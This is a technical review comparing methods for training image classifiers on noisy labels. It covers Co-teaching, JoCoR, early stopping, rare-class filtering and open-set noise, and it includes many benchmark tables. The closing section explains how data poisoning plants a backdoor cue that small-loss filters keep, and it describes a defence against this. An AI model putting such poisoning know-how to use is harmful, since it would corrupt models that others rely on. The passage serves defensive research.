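| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 1.6% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
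| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Co-teaching has the highest accuracy in the four noisier tests, while loss correction has the highest in both tests with 20% noise, leading by nearly 8 points on CIFAR-100. Loss correction fails completely under pair noise, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bad estimate of the matrix. Loss correction can work under structured noise when the matrix is right. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, supplied the true matrix for CIFAR-10 with 40% similar-class noise, and loss correction finished at 86.4%, against 75.7% for ordinary training.

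Adding a second network improves on self-paced MentorNet by 14.5 points on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 points in the other five tests.

Later experiments found smaller gains. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) compared Co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 training images, 200 classes). Co-teaching was ahead by 1.2 points under 45% pair noise, 1.6 points under 50% symmetric noise and 0.1 points under 20% symmetric noise. They also tested open-set noise by replacing 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with pictures from other datasets. On the three resulting datasets, ordinary training scored 56 to 63%, self-paced MentorNet 79.3 to 79.7% and Co-teaching 79.4 to 80.1%. Nearly all of the improvement under open-set noise came from small-loss selection, which needs only one network.

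### Early stopping as a rival

The scores for ordinary training are low because the networks had already memorized many wrong labels when they were tested. Stopping training earlier would give a better network, so Gui and colleagues report test accuracy both at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy ("best") and at the end of training ("last").

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, last | Co-teaching, best | Co-teaching, last |
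|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% redrawn | 84.9% | 55.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% redrawn | 78.1% | 33.0% | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% redrawn | 44.9% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 83.2% | 56.1% | 78.2% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar-class 40% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% redrawn | 53.0% | 42.0% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% redrawn | 29.1% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
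| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 48.8% |

Co-teaching had a higher final accuracy than ordinary training in 12 of the 13 CIFAR-10 tests that Gui and colleagues ran, but a higher best accuracy in only three. Tanaka and colleagues found almost the same figures for ordinary training with a different network, which had a best accuracy of 78.4% and a final accuracy of 36.6% when 70% of the labels were redrawn.

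On CIFAR-100, Co-teaching is still better in seven of eight tests after early stopping. It also leads on WebVision, which has real label errors, by 63.6% to 58.2% at the best epoch. Early stopping is therefore a strong alternative to Co-teaching on CIFAR-10, but a weaker one on the harder datasets.

Co-teaching's low accuracy at 70% noise is surprising because 85% of the labels it selected were correct in the previous section's precision comparison. The one-network method of Gui and colleagues kept fewer examples and still reached 82.2%, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the low accuracy. Their method ranks the examples only after a full training run, whereas Co-teaching begins dropping them in the first epochs, when the rankings are still poor. This difference may also explain why Co-teaching stayed near chance at 90% noise, but Gui and colleagues didn't test that.

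#### Whether the validation labels were clean

Early stopping has an advantage in this comparison if the validation labels are correct. Gui and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images for validation and cite Tanaka and colleagues for the procedure. Tanaka and colleagues held out 10% of the training data before adding wrong labels to the rest, so the validation labels in both papers were probably correct, although neither group states this explicitly.

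Co-teaching also had an advantage, because Gui and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. In practice, a developer would have to estimate that rate from hand-checked labels, which could also serve as a validation set. With 400 checked labels and an accuracy of about 78%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. That is too large to choose between neighbouring epochs, but small enough to detect a fall from 78% to 33%.

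Noisy validation labels can also be used to choose the best epoch if the noise is symmetric. Suppose each label in a dataset with *K* classes has a probability *r* of being redrawn at random. A network with true accuracy *a* then matches (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*/*K* of the validation labels on average. At 70% noise on CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 78.1% would appear as 30.4%, and 33.0% would appear as 16.9%. The best epoch still has the highest expected score, although the differences between epochs are smaller.

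Pair noise hides the fall much more. With 40% pair noise, if all of the network's mistakes go to the class that also receives the wrong labels, the network matches 0.4 + 0.2*a* of the validation labels. The 27-point fall in the table would then appear as a fall of about 5 points. Label errors that depend on the example are worse still, because a network can score higher on such labels by learning the annotators' mistakes.

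The learning rate (the size of each training step) can also help decide when to stop training if there are no clean labels. Tanaka and colleagues found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise stayed high throughout 120 epochs at a learning rate of 0.2, but rose and then fell at 0.02. When they started at 0.2 and cut the rate to 0.02 after 40 epochs, accuracy began to fall at about that point. Saving the network just before the first large cut is therefore an alternative that takes little extra work and can be compared with any filter.

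Early stopping helped less with real label errors. On Clothing1M, Tanaka and colleagues used clean validation images, and ordinary training reached 69.2% accuracy at its best epoch and 66.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell only slightly in the web-noise results of Jiang and colleagues, described earlier.

### Why the two networks become alike

Two networks can correct each other only while their selections differ. If both select the same 70 examples from a batch, each trains on the examples it would have selected for itself.

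To measure how this difference changes, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on MNIST, with ten repetitions. They compared the networks' predicted probabilities using total variation, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The two networks' predictions gradually converged under Co-teaching but stayed further apart under the Decoupling rule.

That result comes from small networks on an easy dataset, and the measure averages over all examples, including correctly labelled photographs, on which two good networks should agree. A better test of whether the second network still helps is to compare the two networks' losses on the wrong labels alone. Someone running Co-teaching can do this by planting label errors or finding some by hand, then counting how many of the wrong labels selected by one network would be rejected by the other. If the count is near zero, the exchange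 no longer protects against those errors.

### Co-teaching+ and the disagreement rule

Yu and colleagues proposed Co-teaching+ to keep the two networks different. It adds the Decoupling rule to Co-teaching by first keeping only the examples in each batch for which the networks predict different classes. Each network then selects the lowest-loss examples from that group for the other to learn from. For CIFAR-10, the method starts with 20 epochs of ordinary Co-teaching, because two untrained networks disagree on almost every example and their disagreement doesn't yet help select useful ones.

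On Tiny-ImageNet, Co-teaching+ was more accurate than Co-teaching under symmetric noise, reaching 41.2% against 37.1% at 50% noise and 47.7% against 45.6% at 20% noise. Under 45% pair noise it was slightly less accurate, at 26.5% against 27.4%.

The double selection can leave very few examples to train on. Suppose 80% of labels are wrong and the networks disagree on 30% of a batch of 128. That leaves 38 examples, and keeping the best fifth leaves about eight, compared with 26 under Co-teaching. *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested this noise level on MNIST. Co-teaching+ averaged 58.9% accuracy and varied widely between runs, while Co-teaching averaged 79.7%.

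### JoCoR and the agreement rule

Wei and colleagues took the opposite approach in JoCoR, short for "joint training with co-regularization". Instead of exchanging examples, the two networks share one loss. For each example, it is

ℓ = (1 − *λ*)(CE<sub>A</sub> + CE<sub>B</sub>) + *λ*[KL(*p*<sub>A</sub>‖*p*<sub>B</sub>) + KL(*p*<sub>B</sub>‖*p*<sub>A</sub>)]

CE<sub>A</sub> and CE<sub>B</sub> are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the given label. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) terms measure how much the networks' predicted probabilities differ, and are zero when the predictions are identical. The weight *λ* sets the balance between fitting the label and making the networks agree. JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss and trains both networks on them.

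For example, in a task with two classes, the networks might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to one photograph's label, and both assign 0.52 to another's. The two cross-entropy losses add up to 1.31 for each photograph. With the agreement term included and *λ* = 0.5, the joint loss is 1.57 for the first photograph and 0.65 for the second, so JoCoR selects the second, on which the networks agree, before the first.

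This preference assumes that two networks usually agree on correct labels and rarely agree on wrong ones. The assumption is weakest for classes that look alike. If both networks predict the same class probabilities for an automobile labelled "truck", the agreement term is zero and the example is easily selected despite its wrong label. The shared loss also trains the networks to agree, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a label is correct as training continues.

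The table shows test accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the last ten epochs. The "similar-class" noise affects only half of the classes, so its overall noise rate is 20%.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 79.6% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Symmetric 50% | 52.7% | 69.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Symmetric 80% | 23.4% | 28.5% | 79.7% | 58.9% | 84.9% |
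| Similar-class 40% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 95.2% |

These figures are comparable only with each other. Ordinary training on MNIST with 20% symmetric noise scored 94.1% in tests by Han and colleagues, more than 14 points higher than in this table.

On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, Wei and colleagues report accuracies of 67.2% for ordinary training, 69.2% for Co-teaching, 59.3% for Co-teaching+ and 70.3% for JoCoR. Co-teaching+ therefore did worse than training with no filter. Tanaka and colleagues matched Co-teaching's 69.2% using ordinary training with early stopping, although they used a larger network.

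### Why opposite rules can both help

The disagreement rule in Co-teaching+ skips examples that both networks classify the same way. The agreement term in JoCoR penalizes differences between the two networks' predictions. Both methods also use small-loss selection. Decoupling uses the disagreement rule alone and does badly when noise is heavy.

Yu and colleagues argue that the disagreement rule keeps the two networks different, while Wei and colleagues argue that it makes them more alike because it trains both on examples where they differ. Both effects are possible. Training both networks towards the same label reduces their difference on that example, but the rule stops using the example once they agree on it. Co-teaching keeps training both networks on easy examples until their probabilities are nearly identical, which would explain why Yu and colleagues found that its networks become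 similar faster.

Gui and colleagues later ran all three methods with the same larger network. The table shows accuracy at the best validation epoch, and its last column gives the results for their own method, which trains one network twice.

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR | One network trained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70% redrawn | 65.8% | 77.4% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
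| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 78.2% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, similar-class 40% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% redrawn | 63.7% | 63.2% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% redrawn | 12.8% | 11.5% | 23.4% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| WebVision | 63.6% | 63.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% |

Co-teaching+ beats Co-teaching in 11 of the 13 CIFAR-10 tests but does worse in all eight CIFAR-100 tests, although Yu and colleagues had reported consistent gains on both datasets. JoCoR's agreement rule has a better record, beating Co-teaching in 20 of the 21 tests.

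JoCoR trains two networks towards the same predictions, which probably helps in itself by making it harder for either one to memorize an isolated label. Its advantage over Co-teaching doesn't seem to come mainly from cleaner selection. With 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, 86.5% of the labels JoCoR selected were correct, only about a point more than for Co-teaching, but JoCoR's accuracy was nearly 14 points higher. It still beats ordinary training with early stopping in only seven of the 13 CIFAR-10 tests.

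### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test of the second network would compare it with other approaches that use the same computation. Averaging two networks usually raises accuracy even on clean data, so one control is to train two independent networks, each selecting its own examples, and average their predictions. Another is to train a single network for twice as long or with a larger architecture. None of the comparisons above includes these controls.

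Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, show how easily the two effects get mixed up. They trained two networks separately until convergence, then continued training them with Co-teaching for 30 epochs. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with an estimated 8% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 79.4% for an ordinary single network to 82.2% after Co-teaching. With networks that used a form of dropout designed to suppress less important features, it rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. On Clothing1M, Co-teaching raised the accuracy of the networks with dropout from 73.1% to 74.9%.

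The higher figures are the accuracy of the two networks combined, while the lower ones are for single networks, so the gains of 2 to 3 points include the effects of averaging and of extra training. The combined pair's accuracy before Co-teaching would show how much of the gain comes from averaging, but the paper doesn't report it.

The method of Gui and colleagues gives the closest available comparison between one network and two at equal compute. It trains one network twice, recording the mean loss of every example in the first run and training on the selected examples in the second. It beats Co-teaching in all 13 CIFAR-10 tests and seven of eight CIFAR-100 tests, and beats JoCoR in 19 of the 21. These results show that one network can do as well as two with similar compute. However, the method also selects examples within each given label and keeps fewer of them, so the results don't show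 whether a second network would help if everything else were equal.

For a new dataset, it makes sense to start with three baselines that take less compute: an early-stopped network, a network trained twice, and an average of two ordinary networks. Co-teaching or JoCoR is worth using if it beats all three on clean labels. JoCoR is the better one to try first, unless the hand-checked sample shows many look-alike errors that both networks accept.

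### Later uses

*On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2022) adapts JoCoR to satellite and aerial images, which can have several labels each, such as "forest" and "river". An image can have both correct and wrong labels, so the adapted method selects individual labels with low loss instead of whole images.

*Reciprocal Teaching* (2026) addresses datasets in which several people label the same examples. It trains a separate model for each annotator, and a teacher model then separates correct labels from wrong ones for a student. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for multiple annotators, especially with heavy noise, few annotators and many classes. The annotator models learn from different people's labels, which makes them differ more substantially than random starting weights would. They still don't have independent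 views of the data, because annotators who look at the same blurred photograph can make the same mistake.

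## Where the selection keeps wrong labels and discards right ones

Some selection mistakes come from the data and are common to nearly every network, so a second network can't correct them. Small-loss selection keeps a wrong label when the photograph closely resembles the class the label names, and it discards a right label when the class is so rare that the network has barely learned it. Average test accuracy and overall label precision can both be high despite these mistakes.

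### Wrong labels that the network fits early

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of airplanes above the sea. If one of them has the label "ship", a network can fit that label within a few epochs, because blue water is one of the first things it associates with ships. Such an image is a mislabelled easy example, and its loss is low from the start.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested whether wrong labels that a network learns early do more harm than other wrong labels. They added 40% instance-dependent noise to CIFAR-10 and trained a network on all 50,000 images. For each image, they recorded the first epoch at which the prediction had matched the given label twice in a row. They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by this learning time and split them into five groups of 4,000. They then combined each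 group separately with the 30,000 correctly labelled images, which gave five datasets with about 12% wrong labels each. They trained new networks from scratch on these datasets, and test accuracy was clearly lowest for the one with the earliest-learned errors. The same happened on CIFAR-100.

They also estimated how much each training example raises or lowers the loss on clean validation images, with a higher score meaning more harm. The 4,000 wrong labels learned first had an average score of 4.96, and the 4,000 learned last averaged 3.01. The correct labels learned first scored −2.22, so they helped.

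To explain the difference, the team measured where mislabelled images lie among the network's internal features at epoch 10, this time with 20% noise. Of the mislabelled easy examples, 53.8% were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. Part of this result follows from the definition of an easy example, since a network that predicts "ship" for an image will usually place it near the ships. A second experiment gives better evidence, because a network first trained only on correct labels still learned the earliest group of errors much faster than the later groups, so the images themselves must be easy to confuse.

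These errors are hard to notice because they look like the best examples in the dataset. Some become detectable later in training, when the network has trained on enough airplanes to recognize one above water. It then confidently predicts "airplane" instead of "ship".

### Rechecking the early selection with a later model

Early Cutting, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, looks for this change. It adds a second check to *Late Stopping*:

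1. Train a network and keep the examples with the earliest learning times.
2. Take the earliest two thirds of those, and evaluate them with the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit.
3. Remove an example if its loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is in the bottom 20%.
4. Repeat the selection on the remaining data, for three rounds in total, and train a final network on what is left.

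Suppose the later network gives the airplane above the sea a probability of 0.97 for "airplane" and 0.01 for its label, "ship". The network is confident, and the loss on the label is 4.6. If small changes to the pixels hardly affect the loss, the prediction is also stable, and the method removes the image. With 40% noise, each round keeps about 84% of the examples, which leaves 60% after three rounds.

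The later network has already begun to memorize errors, but the method relies on it only where it confidently predicts a different label from the given one. Once the network has memorized a given label, it predicts that label and no longer disagrees with it.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10 when the early selection is the same and only the recheck differs. All four kinds of noise have a nominal rate of 40%.

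| Noise | Accuracy without recheck | Accuracy with recheck | Wrong labels kept, without and with | Examples removed | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4% | 89.7% | 4.6%, 4.9% | 98 | 56% |
| Similar-class | 84.3% | 84.9% | 3.4%, 3.3% | 191 | 95% |
| Pair | 84.7% | 85.9% | 10.2%, 9.5% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 83.1% | 84.3% | 12.5%, 12.1% | 300 | 91% |

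The gains are small, and the recheck removes few examples. Under instance-dependent noise, it found about 274 of the more than 3,700 wrong labels that the selection had let through. A gain of 1.2 points from so few removals fits the claim that these errors are unusually harmful, but the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this comparison. Under pair noise, more than half of the removed examples had correct labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that losing them does little harm because examples learned early are plentiful and resemble one another.

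The loss criterion matters most. Without it, accuracy fell to 82.4%, below the 83.1% reached with no recheck. This makes sense because confident, stable predictions are also typical of easy examples with correct labels.

Early Cutting has a larger lead in the paper's main comparison. With 40% instance-dependent noise, it reached 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.3% and 61.7% for *Late Stopping* and 81.9% and 59.5% for Co-teaching. But the full method also trains two networks on each other's predictions and uses moving averages to stabilize training, so the table above is a better measure of what the recheck adds.

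The recheck took about 70 seconds in total on CIFAR-10. The method is slow because it repeats the training, taking about 15 hours on CIFAR-100. A single-round version took 9 hours and lost only 0.4 points, so it is the better one to try first.

Early Cutting can't detect a wrong label that the later network also predicts. If annotators label most airplanes above water "ship", the network learns to predict "ship" for those images. Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on image classification, and they warn that the recheck may remove correct labels from rare classes.

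### Correct labels from rare classes

The clearest evidence that selection can discard correct labels comes from *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten methods on seven collections of medical images. One collection, DermaMNIST, has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. With 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching, an older filter, discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero.

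Suppose 70% of the images in a dataset belong to one class and 1% to another. One of the first things a network learns is how common each class is. If it has learned only that, it gives every image a probability of 0.70 for the common class and 0.01 for the rare one. The loss is then 0.36 for every image labelled with the common class and 4.61 for every image labelled with the rare class, whether the label is right or wrong. A filter that drops the 20% of each batch with the highest losses will drop the rare class first.

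Exchanging examples between two networks doesn't protect rare classes, because the class frequencies are the same for both. Once neither network trains on a rare class, the loss on that class can't fall, so its examples are never selected again. On DermaMNIST, correctly labelled images of the two lost classes had higher losses than most wrongly labelled images.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this failure. The table gives accuracy on DermaMNIST over the last five epochs. DISC is a semi-supervised method that sets a threshold for each example and relabels some of the examples it rejects.

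| Instance-dependent noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% |

At 50% noise, Co-teaching and DISC still did worse than ordinary training on most classes. All three filters appear to help overall, but the lead of Co-teaching and DISC came from the largest class, which contains about two thirds of the images. A network that always predicted that class would score about 67%, close to both of DivideMix's results.

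Ma and colleagues also tested whether rarity itself is the cause. They thinned PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes of similar size, until the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. On the original data with 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat ordinary training in every class. On the thinned version, they still had higher overall accuracy (87.6% and 88.2%, against 82.5%) but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. The thinned dataset is also much smaller, but having fewer images would hurt ordinary training too.

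The same pattern appeared with real clinical errors in DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs with noisy labels from community health workers and correct ones from experts. Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the first three of five disease grades and failed completely on the last two. If the grades run in the usual order, the last two are the most severe, which a screening program most needs to find.

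The simplest way to detect this failure is to count how many examples the filter keeps from each given label in every epoch, and to report test accuracy by class. If the share kept from a label falls towards zero, that label needs checking by hand before training continues.

### Thresholds for each class, and their limits

Selecting within each given label, as Gui and colleagues do, prevents a filter from removing a whole class. Ma and colleagues instead keep a confidence threshold but make it lower for rare classes. For a class with *n*<sub>k</sub> examples, they compute

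*α*<sub>k</sub> = (ln *n*<sub>k</sub> − ln *n*<sub>min</sub>) / (ln *n*<sub>max</sub> − ln *n*<sub>min</sub>)

which is 0 for the rarest class and 1 for the most common. The threshold should then be *λ*<sub>rare</sub> + (*λ*<sub>common</sub> − *λ*<sub>rare</sub>)*α*<sub>k</sub>. With classes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images and thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, the three classes get 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The formula printed in the paper runs the other way and gives the rarest class the threshold meant for the most common one, so anyone who implements it should check the direction.

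They added these thresholds to DISC and made two other changes, one of which replaces the warm-up penalty on confident predictions because that penalty further slows the learning of rare classes. The table shows accuracy on three datasets with real label errors. The first column gives accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on *noisy* validation labels, and the others average the last five epochs.

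| Dataset | Ordinary, early-stopped | Ordinary | Co-teaching | DivideMix | DISC | Modified DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD (retinas) | 59.4% | 46.4% | 38.3% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinas) | 67.2% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 34.3% | 37.1% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 31.4% | 40.7% |

The changes raised DISC's accuracy by 9 to 14 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the thresholds. Co-teaching, DivideMix and the original DISC did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. On DRTiD, ordinary training with early stopping beat even the modified method.

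Thresholds of this kind also depend on the number of labels in each class, which noise can distort. In the earlier example with 1,000 ambulances and 20,000 trucks, annotators produced 1,900 "ambulance" labels, so the class looks almost twice as common as it is. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) describes two methods for data with rare classes. TABASCO addresses rare classes that noise makes look more common by separating examples with two measures instead of one, and CNLCU accepts some high-loss examples as correctly labeled. According to the paper, both methods fall short when noise is heavy, because rare examples and mislabeled ones become too hard to tell apart.

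The same trade-off exists outside classification. *TailedCore* (2025) studies systems that find defective products by learning what normal ones look like, using training images that contain some unmarked defects. One method removed unusual image patches, which deleted the defects along with most of the rare products. Another sampled the most varied patches and kept both the defects and the rare products. *TailedCore* first identifies rare products from a summary of the whole image that small defects hardly affect, then filters only the common products for defects.

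### Rare subgroups and the case for up-weighting

A rare subgroup has no label of its own, so thresholds for each class can't protect it. If 1% of the images labelled "truck" show fire engines, a filter can discard all of them and still keep a normal share of trucks, and class-level accuracy would barely change. Detecting this requires comparing rejection rates across groups defined by other information, such as the camera, hospital or dialect an example came from, or the features of a pretrained model. A filter can also keep wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues on subgroups in which most examples have the same wrong label, so the network learns the error as part of the class.

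Researchers who want better accuracy on minorities often do the reverse of small-loss selection and give high-loss examples more weight. Suppose a dataset has 9,400 ordinary correct labels, 100 correct labels from a rare group and 500 wrong labels, and the network gives these labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 respectively. Since each example's gradient is proportional to one minus this probability, the wrong labels supply 46% of the total. If the 600 examples with the highest losses get five times the weight, the rare group's share rises from 8% to 12%, but the wrong labels' share rises to 73%. A small-loss filter that removes the same 600 examples discards the entire rare group along with the errors.

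*CARE* (2026) describes the same conflict for whole classes and adds that rare classes typically have higher noise rates, which makes up-weighting them riskier. The loss doesn't indicate which high-loss examples deserve more weight. Checking by hand is most useful here, because the rare group is small and each correct label saved is more valuable than another ordinary label. In the example, a reviewer would check 600 labels rather than 10,000.

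### Errors that real annotators make

Human errors combine both problems, because people confuse the same images that networks do. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that wrong human labels in CIFAR-10 tended to be the nearest other class in the network's feature space. The network had learned one tight group of mislabelled deer images, which were often labelled "horse".

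Errors in the human labels for CIFAR-100 follow stronger patterns. Wei and colleagues found that, for most classes, workers' wrong labels fell into fewer than four other classes. Although every class has 500 images, the label "man" appears at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one wrong label is more common than the correct one. These classes violate the diagonal-dominance condition, so even an ideal network would give the wrong label a higher probability than the correct one.

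Yuan and colleagues ran the same methods on artificial and human label noise, which allows a direct comparison at a noise rate of about 40%. RLM filters examples using a more robust estimate of each one's loss.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | *Late Stopping* | RLM | Early Cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 82.6% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 82.8% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
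| CIFAR-10, human ("worst") | 80.0% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 51.8% | 65.4% | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 51.6% | 61.7% | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-100, human | 54.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 66.5% |

On CIFAR-10, filtering helps about as much with human errors as with artificial ones, although final accuracy is a few points lower. On CIFAR-100, *Late Stopping* gains 13.6 points over ordinary training under symmetric noise but only 2.8 points with human labels, and RLM's gain falls from 15.9 to 3.4. Early Cutting keeps more of its gain, which falls from 21 points to 12. A filter tested only on artificial noise may therefore help far less with human labels when there are many similar classes.

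Results on web images are mixed. On the 50-class WebVision benchmark, Early Cutting raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.8%, slightly more than its gain on ImageNet with 40% symmetric noise, from 68.0% to 73.3%. On Clothing1M, JoCoR gained only 3 points over ordinary training and Co-teaching+ lost 8.

Batch-by-batch selection has weak real-world results, and the type of error seems to matter more than the method's assumption that every batch has the same noise rate. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results to that assumption, but it probably isn't the main reason, because the number of wrong labels varies between shuffled batches under artificial noise too.

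#### Product titles

The best test of this on text uses data from Allegro, an online marketplace. In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, such as a smartphone under phone batteries, and customer complaints or staff reviews supplied the correct category. The team also created artificial versions of the dataset by changing 15% of the correct labels, and fine-tuned a language model on each version.

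With correct labels, ordinary training reached 74.9%. Artificial errors lowered this to between 70.8% and 72.0%, even when they moved products only between neighbouring categories. The sellers' real errors lowered it to 63.7%. The early-learning regularization of Liu and colleagues, the best method for structured artificial noise, gained 1.3 points on average on that noise but nothing on the real errors. Co-teaching+ and self-paced selection, which both rely on small losses, made the model worse, by 2.7 and 4.6 points respectively.

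Rączkowska and colleagues measured how often models predicted the seller's wrong category for mislabeled held-out products, which most studies don't measure. On the real errors, the models did this often. Memorizing individual errors wouldn't cause this on products the models had never seen, so they had learned the sellers' mistakes as a general rule. Sellers had misplaced about 15% of the test products, so a model that repeats those mistakes can lose up to 15 points. The drop of 11 points is consistent with that.

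This count is a useful check for any filter. It requires a few hundred held-out examples whose labels are known to be wrong, and the rate should fall if the filter works. If the rate doesn't fall, changing the threshold is unlikely to help, and it is better to have experts relabel examples from the pairs of classes that annotators confuse most.

*NoisywikiHow* (2023), a dataset of how-to articles, supports one of these findings by reporting that many methods can handle artificial noise but not real noise. It contradicts another by reporting that ordinary training generalizes much better under real noise than under artificial noise at the same rate. Rączkowska and colleagues dispute that the dataset's noise is real, because annotators first cleaned the data and the researchers then injected errors. The Allegro errors are stronger evidence on this point because they come from actual sellers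 and have verified corrections.

### Images that belong to none of the classes

In open-set noise, a mislabelled image shows something outside the classes, such as a leopard labelled "cat" in a dataset with no leopard class. When the image resembles none of the classes, the network gives its label little probability, and small-loss selection easily rejects it. A leopard labelled "cat" is harder to reject because it resembles a cat. Keeping it may not lower test accuracy, since the test set usually contains no leopards, but a deployed model will classify leopards as cats.

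Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, report results on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the classes count as outside the list. They corrupt a share *n* of the remaining labels, so the total noise rate is 0.2 + 0.8*n*. The settings they call 20%, 50% and 80% therefore contain 36%, 60% and 84% wrong labels. The last column shows results for their own method.

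| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 29.4% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| 60% | 13.9% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 50.6% | 61.6% |
| 84% | 4.2% | 16.6% | 12.3% | 12.9% | 39.9% |

Small-loss selection helps a lot here, as in the earlier open-set tests. Co-teaching+ does worse than Co-teaching in every row. On three sets of web photographs, Co-teaching+ averages 73.9%, compared with 80.4% for Co-teaching and 81.5% for JoCoR. A likely reason is its disagreement rule. Networks easily disagree about an image that fits none of the classes, so the rule concentrates training on the images that should be discarded.

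Zhao and colleagues argue that small-loss selection keeps too few correct labels, and they add a second test to recover more. An example passes the first test if its score, based on the same divergence that Jo-SNC uses, exceeds 0.75. It passes the second if the network gives its label a probability above 0.9. By the formula given earlier, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of about 0.58, so every example that passes the second test also passes the first. The second test therefore has no effect as described, and the method's gains must come from something else.

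Like Jo-SNC, the method then compares predictions for two distorted copies of each rejected image. It discards the image if the predicted classes differ, which carries the same risk as in Jo-SNC for hard images from the listed classes. If the predictions agree and the network is confident enough, the method may relabel the image. It helps to give reviewers a "none of these" option during a hand check, because a reviewer who has to choose a class will record an open-set error as an ordinary one, or miss it.

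### Errors that someone planted

An attacker can poison a dataset by adding the same cue to many examples and giving them all one label. Suppose 500 photographs of different things have a small yellow square in one corner and the label "ship". Each of these examples shifts the weights that respond to the square toward predicting "ship", and no other example counteracts this because the square appears nowhere else. The network can learn to connect the square with "ship" before it learns what most ships look like. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) and later work found that networks often fit poisoned examples of this kind faster than clean ones.

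Small-loss selection then preferentially keeps the poisoned examples and may increase their share of the training data. Two networks make the same predictions on them, and a network learns them among the earliest and doesn't forget them. Early Cutting doesn't catch them either, because the later network's predictions match their labels. Accuracy on clean test images stays normal, since none of them contains the square.

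The symptom appears among the examples with the lowest loss, whereas filters usually examine those with the highest. If the loss of a group of examples falls to almost zero in the first few epochs, well before the rest of their class, someone should check what those examples have in common. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses this early drop to isolate suspect examples, then trains the network to forget them. The method fails if the attacker makes the cue faint or varied enough that the network learns it at an ordinary speed.

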